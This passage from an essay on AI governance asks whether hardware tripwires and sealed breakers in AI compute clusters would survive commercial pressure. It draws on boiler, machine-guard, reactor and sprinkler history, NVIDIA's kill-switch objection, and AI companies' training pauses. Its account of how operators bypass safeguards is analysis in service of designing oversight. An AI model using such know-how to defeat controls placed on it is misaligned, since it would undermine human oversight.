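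A follow-up survey between 2020 and 2022 covered more industries. *Aktuelle Zahlen zum Manipulationsgeschehen*, published by DGUV, the accident insurers' umbrella organisation, reports that the 839 respondents estimated that guards were out of action on 27.2 percent of machines, including 10 percent permanently. This figure can't be compared directly with the worse one from 2006, because the earlier survey asked about guards in metalworking and the later one asked about machines in many industries.

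Supervisors' behaviour seems to matter a great deal. Where a supervisor had tolerated at least one bypass, respondents estimated that 33 percent of machines were bypassed, compared with 22.9 percent where supervisors did not tolerate it. Of the first group of workplaces, 36.8 percent had had an accident as a result of bypassing, about twice the 17.9 percent in the second group. In *Manipulation von Schutzeinrichtungen an Maschinen*, a summary of the survey, Otto (2022) concludes that supervisors are the best protection until every workplace has guards that are convenient to use and hard to defeat.

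About 45 percent of respondents said that people often or constantly bypassed movable guards such as interlocked doors, but only 15 percent said so of devices such as light barriers, which usually interfere less with the work. This suggests that the time and effort a safeguard adds to the work affect whether it stays in use at least as much as how hard it is to disable.

### Reactors, boilers and sprinklers that kept their protection

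Commercial pressure does not always weaken safety mechanisms. A typical US nuclear reactor had roughly seven unplanned automatic shutdowns a year around 1980 and fewer than one by the 2000s. Over the same period, US reactors' output rose from less than 60 percent of the maximum possible to about 90 percent. Fewer shutdowns explain only part of that increase, since plants also shortened their refuelling stops, but higher output was clearly compatible with working automatic shutdown systems.

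The plants reduced shutdowns mainly by fixing what caused them, such as unreliable pumps, poor maintenance and mistakes during testing. Some also obtained permission to change set points or remove trips that analysis had shown to be unnecessary. Owners need the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's approval to change a reactor's main trip settings, because these are part of its operating licence. The commission also has inspectors based at every plant.

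This system still allows owners to run reactors harder, and the commission has approved well over a hundred power increases since the 1970s. Some of the smaller increases came from measuring water flow more accurately, which allowed the reactor to run closer to the same safety limit. A cluster operator could similarly fit better sensors and make a case for a higher power limit, as long as someone other than the operator judged that case.

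Insurance helped keep boiler rules in force. According to Design World, the Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company began a year after the steamboat *Sultana* exploded in 1865, and it combined insurance with inspections. An insurer that pays for explosions has its own reason to look for tied-down safety valves, and it can refuse to cover an owner who will not fix them. Insurers also encouraged factory owners to install sprinklers by offering lower premiums to those who did.

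The table compares these cases with the thermal trip that already protects accelerators.

| Safeguard | Who can change or disable it | Who checks from outside | Effect on normal work | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steamboat valve before 1852 | The crew, in moments | Inspectors under a weak law | Limits power and speed | Crews sometimes held it shut |
| German machine guards | Workers, in about 12 minutes | Accident insurers' inspectors, on visits | Often slows work or blocks the view | Frequent bypassing |
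| US reactor trips | The owner, only with the regulator's approval | Inspectors based at the plant | Small, once false trips became rare | Trips survived while output rose |
| Fire sprinklers | The owner can close the water valve | Fire officials and insurers | None until there is a fire or leak | Usually work, though closed valves remain a problem |
| A chip's thermal trip | Mostly the chip's maker | Usually nobody | None at normal temperatures | Operators leave it on |

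The safeguards that lasted generally had outside inspectors, few false trips, little effect on output, and settings that the operator could not quietly change. The fourth step of the pessimistic argument therefore describes what tends to happen when those conditions are missing, but it is too strong as a general rule.

### Who suffers if the trip is missing

Unlike the other safeguards, the chip's thermal trip stays in place without inspectors because it benefits the people who could disable it. An operator who removed it would save very little and could lose a hall full of accelerators.

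A trip meant to stop a dangerous AI system is different, because most of the harm it prevents would fall on other people. Suppose the trip costs an operator $12 million a year in false stops and has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of preventing a disaster that would cost the world $1 trillion. On average it prevents $100 million of harm a year, far more than it costs. But a company can't lose more than it is worth. If bankruptcy would cost the owners $50 billion, the trip saves them an average of only $5 million a year, less than half its cost, so a company that considered only its own finances would remove it.

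The numbers are invented, and nobody can estimate such a probability well. Companies would have more reason for caution because a disaster could bring criminal charges or new laws that closed the whole industry. But the gap between private and public benefit is the main reason to doubt that experience with equipment protection will carry over to AI.

Boilers and reactors fall in between. An exploding boiler killed passengers but also destroyed the owner's boat. The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania wrecked a nearly new reactor, and other owners knew another accident could threaten their plants too.

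Insurance would be a weaker remedy for AI than it was for boilers. Insurers could learn from hundreds of boiler explosions how much to charge and what to inspect. They have no such record for AI disasters, and the largest imaginable losses exceed what any insurer could pay. A regulator would probably have to replace both the insurer and the inspector.

Other safeguards lasted partly because they rarely tripped by mistake and reduced output very little. Those are the hardest conditions for a thermal tripwire in a cluster to meet. A current limit low enough to restrain training would permanently reduce output, so the operator would have a constant reason to defeat it. A hand-operated breaker with a seal on its wiring is much easier to tolerate because it doesn't respond to temperature or reduce output in normal operation. Running the hardware hot therefore gives nobody a reason to remove it,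 but the breaker does nothing until a person operates it.

### NVIDIA's objection to kill switches

Sealed settings also face opposition from NVIDIA, the leading maker of accelerators, which objects to controls that the customer cannot override. MLex's *Nvidia defends GPU security again after China summons over alleged backdoors* (2025) reports that the company's chief security officer, David Reber Jr., set out this position in August 2025, after a Chinese regulator summoned NVIDIA over alleged security risks in its chips.

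NVIDIA's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* argues that a built-in kill switch would be "a gift to hackers and hostile actors" and would create a single point of failure in chips that also run medical scanners, air-traffic systems and self-driving cars. It cites the Clipper chip, an encryption device that the US government introduced in 1993 with a backdoor that let officials read messages. Researchers found basic flaws in the chip, and NVIDIA says the backdoor's mere existence undermined users' confidence.

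The objection is strong against a secret or remote control that someone could activate with one stolen key. It is weaker against a licence circuit with public rules and keys held by several parties, and it hardly applies to a breaker or timer in the owner's building that nobody can operate over a network. A rule limited to data-centre accelerators would also not cover medical scanners and cars.

NVIDIA accepts optional software controls that users control themselves but calls a hardware kill switch "a permanent flaw beyond user control". The 1852 steamboat law put one safety valve beyond the user's control because the user was the person most likely to defeat it. If a safeguard must restrain the chip's owner, it cannot also leave the owner in control, as NVIDIA's principle requires. The company also had a commercial reason to reassure foreign customers. Its security argument may still be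 right, but this motive suggests that manufacturers will not seal chips against their owners unless a law requires it.

### What AI companies did with their own pledges

Anthropic, the developer of Claude, once promised to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, but it dropped that pledge in February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This fits the pessimistic argument well, since the voluntary limit became harder to keep as rivals caught up, and the company was free to change it.

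In the following months, though, two developers paused some of their training. After the July break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks. According to its *Path to Astra* (2026), the company also kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run (training by trial and reward) on hold until 28 August. Anthropic announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking skills and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. In September, OpenAI paused most training and tool use for its most capable models, saying it would resume training only when it was confident in additional safeguards.

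Such pauses can be expensive. Renting 100,000 B200 GPUs for two weeks costs about $185 million at the August price, though a company can give idle accelerators other work. Two of the leading AI companies still sacrificed computing for safety within six months of Anthropic's retreat, which counts against the prediction that such companies will never do so.

However, the pauses are poor evidence that the companies would tolerate an automatic trip. Managers chose what to stop, when to stop it and when to restart it, mostly after incidents that had already embarrassed them. A passive device would take those choices away and sometimes trip when nothing was wrong. The steamboat engineers who rejected the Evans guard were also willing to release steam when they saw a reason to.

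Outside inspection has made some progress. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for independent evaluators to work inside AI companies. News agency ANI reported that Anthropic had committed to this unilaterally and that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had pledged to match it. Evaluators with access to the switchboards could check seals and look for bypass wires in addition to studying models. But their access would depend on the companies' promises, as Anthropic's pause once did.

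When companies compete, a safeguard also needs to apply to all of them, a condition that is easy to miss in the boiler and reactor cases. The 1852 law applied to every passenger steamer, so a captain who left his valve alone did not lose business to one who was free to tie his down. If only one AI company accepted a trip that reduced its computing by 1 percent, it would fall slightly further behind its rivals each year. If all of them had to accept the same trip, each would still lose some computing, but none would gain an advantage by leaving its own cluster unprotected.
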